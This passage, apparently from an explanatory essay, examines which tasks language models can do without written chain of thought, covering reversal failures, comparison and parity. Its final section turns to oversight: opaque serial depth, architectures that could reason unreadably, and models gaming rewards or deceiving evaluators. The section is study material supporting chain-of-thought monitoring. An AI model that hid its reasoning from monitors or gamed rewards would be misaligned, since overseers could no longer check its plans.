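Two-hop recall is only one of the tasks for which researchers have recommended written steps. The table applies the same questions to four others.

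| Task | Possible in one pass? | Does ordinary training teach it? | What writing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop recall | Yes | Yes, if the second link has been used as a second hop | The bridge as an input |
| Reverse recall | Yes | Rarely, for facts seen in one order | Little, without candidates to check |
| Comparing two stored attributes | Yes | Sometimes, after long training | Both attributes as inputs |
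| Adding two independent facts | Yes | Partly, in large models | Both facts as inputs |
| Parity of hidden bits | Yes, with enough numerical precision | Depends on the training method | Small steps that are easier to learn |

Comparison and addition look easier than two-hop recall, since neither fact depends on the other. To test this in another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained GPT-2 models on invented biographies of 100,000 people until the models could recall nearly all the birth dates and 98% of the university majors. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about up to half the people and tested them on the other half.

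Some questions were about birth months and others were about majors, each of which had an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. One version of the training data gave the relevant attributes as a hint before the answer. For the question of how much luckier Anya's major is than Sabrina's, the hint is "Communications; Music" and the answer is −71. The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people.

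| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | With written attributes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is this person's birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Is one person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference in luckiness? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The hints contain the names of the majors but not their scores. After writing "Communications; Music", the model still has to find both scores and subtract one from the other without writing them down, and it does this almost perfectly. The hints therefore help with recall, not arithmetic. Adding dots before the answer made no noticeable difference, so extra positions alone weren't enough for these small models.

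Models seem to fail at comparing majors because they have trouble learning to use recalled facts before writing them out. Limited expressivity can't explain the failures, since 100 majors make only 10,000 possible pairs, and a feed-forward network could store the answer for each. First fine-tuning the models to state people's majors didn't help them compare majors directly. Including hints in half the training examples didn't help either when the model had to answer without a hint in the test. In a larger experiment, even 2.5 million training examples didn't raise accuracy on direct comparisons much above guessing.

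Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that this weakness is inherent to language models. The birth-month results suggest a less absolute conclusion, because direct accuracy on even and odd months rose from 60% to 95% as the number of people in the fine-tuning data grew from 2,500 to 50,000. The small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained to compare ages also succeeded after long training. Transformers can therefore learn to make comparisons directly, though ordinary fine-tuning may teach this very inefficiently.

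Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in 2023 on celebrities' birth dates. It stated the dates correctly 99% of the time, but its direct comparisons were right only 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the model had seen fewer examples for the shorter period. Dates that are closer together may also be harder to tell apart.

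Evidence from larger models suggests that they can sum independent facts without chain of thought, but less reliably than with it. Without chain of thought, DeepSeek V3 got far more sums right than it would have by guessing, but it still got most of them wrong.

A model may need chain of thought even to recall part of a single fact. In one version of the biographies, every birth date had the form "October 2, 1996", and models that could recall the full date often failed when asked only for the year. They had learned to produce the year after the month and day, so they had to write those first. This question has one hop and needs no arithmetic, so the number of hops in a question is a poor predictor of whether a model will need chain of thought.

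Whether a task needs chain of thought can also depend on details of the model, as parity shows. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a one-layer transformer was enough to compute the parity of all the bits in its input. But in theory, this works for inputs of every length only if the precision of the model's numbers can grow slowly with the length. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without MAJORITY gates, and parity is not in AC⁰. When the parity is over a hidden subset of the bits, as in Kim and Suzuki's work, the main obstacle is finding the relevant bits during training.

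### Why written steps don't repair reversal

A chain of thought lets a model combine facts it has learned by writing out the intermediate steps. If it has learned "Ann → Ben" and "Ben → Cat", it can start from Ann, write "Ben", and then write "Cat". But if it has learned only "Ann → Ben", a chain of thought doesn't help it get from Ben to Ann, because the sentence it would need to write begins with "Ann", which is the answer. This is why written reasoning didn't help in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

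The biographies show the same problem on a larger scale. Each one began with the person's name. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models all six details about a person and asked for just the first name, accuracy was close to zero. It stayed close to zero when each person had several biographies with the details in different orders, and when training on the biographies also included reverse questions about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't search their knowledge in reverse. This usually holds after ordinary training, but Wang and Sun later taught standard transformers to reverse facts under some conditions.

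Chain of thought can help if the model can list candidates. If asked for Ben's parent, the model could write down Ann, Dan and Abe, recall each person's child, and choose the one whose child is Ben. Every lookup then runs from parent to child, the direction the model learned. Multiple-choice questions make this easier by supplying the candidates.

Without such a list, the method depends on how easily the model can recall the right name. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list famous actors, and the list would soon include Tom Cruise. To find one of 100,000 invented people, it would first have to be able to name them all, and a full search at ten tokens per person would take a million tokens. Earlier models also struggled to search through many possibilities. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites evidence that they were "greedy reasoners" that had difficulty exploring more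 than one line of reasoning.

An index can make the search unnecessary. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because online copies of the Bible put verse numbers before and after the text, so the model has learned to go from a verse to its number and back. *Pride and Prejudice* has no such numbers, and GPT-4 could give the next sentence of the novel 65.9% of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8% of the time.

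### What this means for oversight

Someone who reads a model's reasoning to check for harmful plans needs to know how much the model could work out without writing anything. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to put an upper bound on this. It breaks a network's calculations into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest sequence of operations that doesn't pass through readable text.

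For the Gemma 3 models, this depth is at most 4,490 operations in the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. An operation is far smaller than a step of reasoning, and looking up one fact may take many operations, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than either figure alone. The larger model has 27 times as many weights, but its maximum depth is only about 2.6 times as great.

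The design of the network matters more. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens and internal vectors of D numbers, the depth grows at most in proportion to

L × (log T + log D).

In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from each token to the next, the corresponding expression is

(L + T) × log D.

Making the text 100 times longer adds only about 7 to log₂ T but multiplies T by 100. A recurrent network could therefore do much more reasoning in one long text without writing it down. A model that fed internal vectors back into its input instead of words could do even more, if nobody could read the vectors.

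In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a specific standard for what counts as readable. By their measure, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. Developers can calculate it before training, so they could see whether a new design might make written reasoning less informative. But depth measures only a model's capacity for unwritten reasoning, and the failures on Ann and Ben show that training may leave much of that capacity unused.

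The results with Nadia rule out a firm limit on two-hop reasoning. Such a limit would have helped oversight. Balesni and colleagues also warn against inferring strong unwritten reasoning from correct answers about real people and places, because a model may have memorized those answers.

Their results also don't show that a model could carry out a long plan without written reasoning. Recalling two pieces of trivia is quite different from working out how to exploit a flaw in a training reward or deceive the people running an evaluation. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend testing oversight directly, by giving AI agents realistic tasks and measuring whether another model that monitors their reasoning catches misbehavior. Such tests would also cover cases where a model needs chain of thought but what it writes doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.
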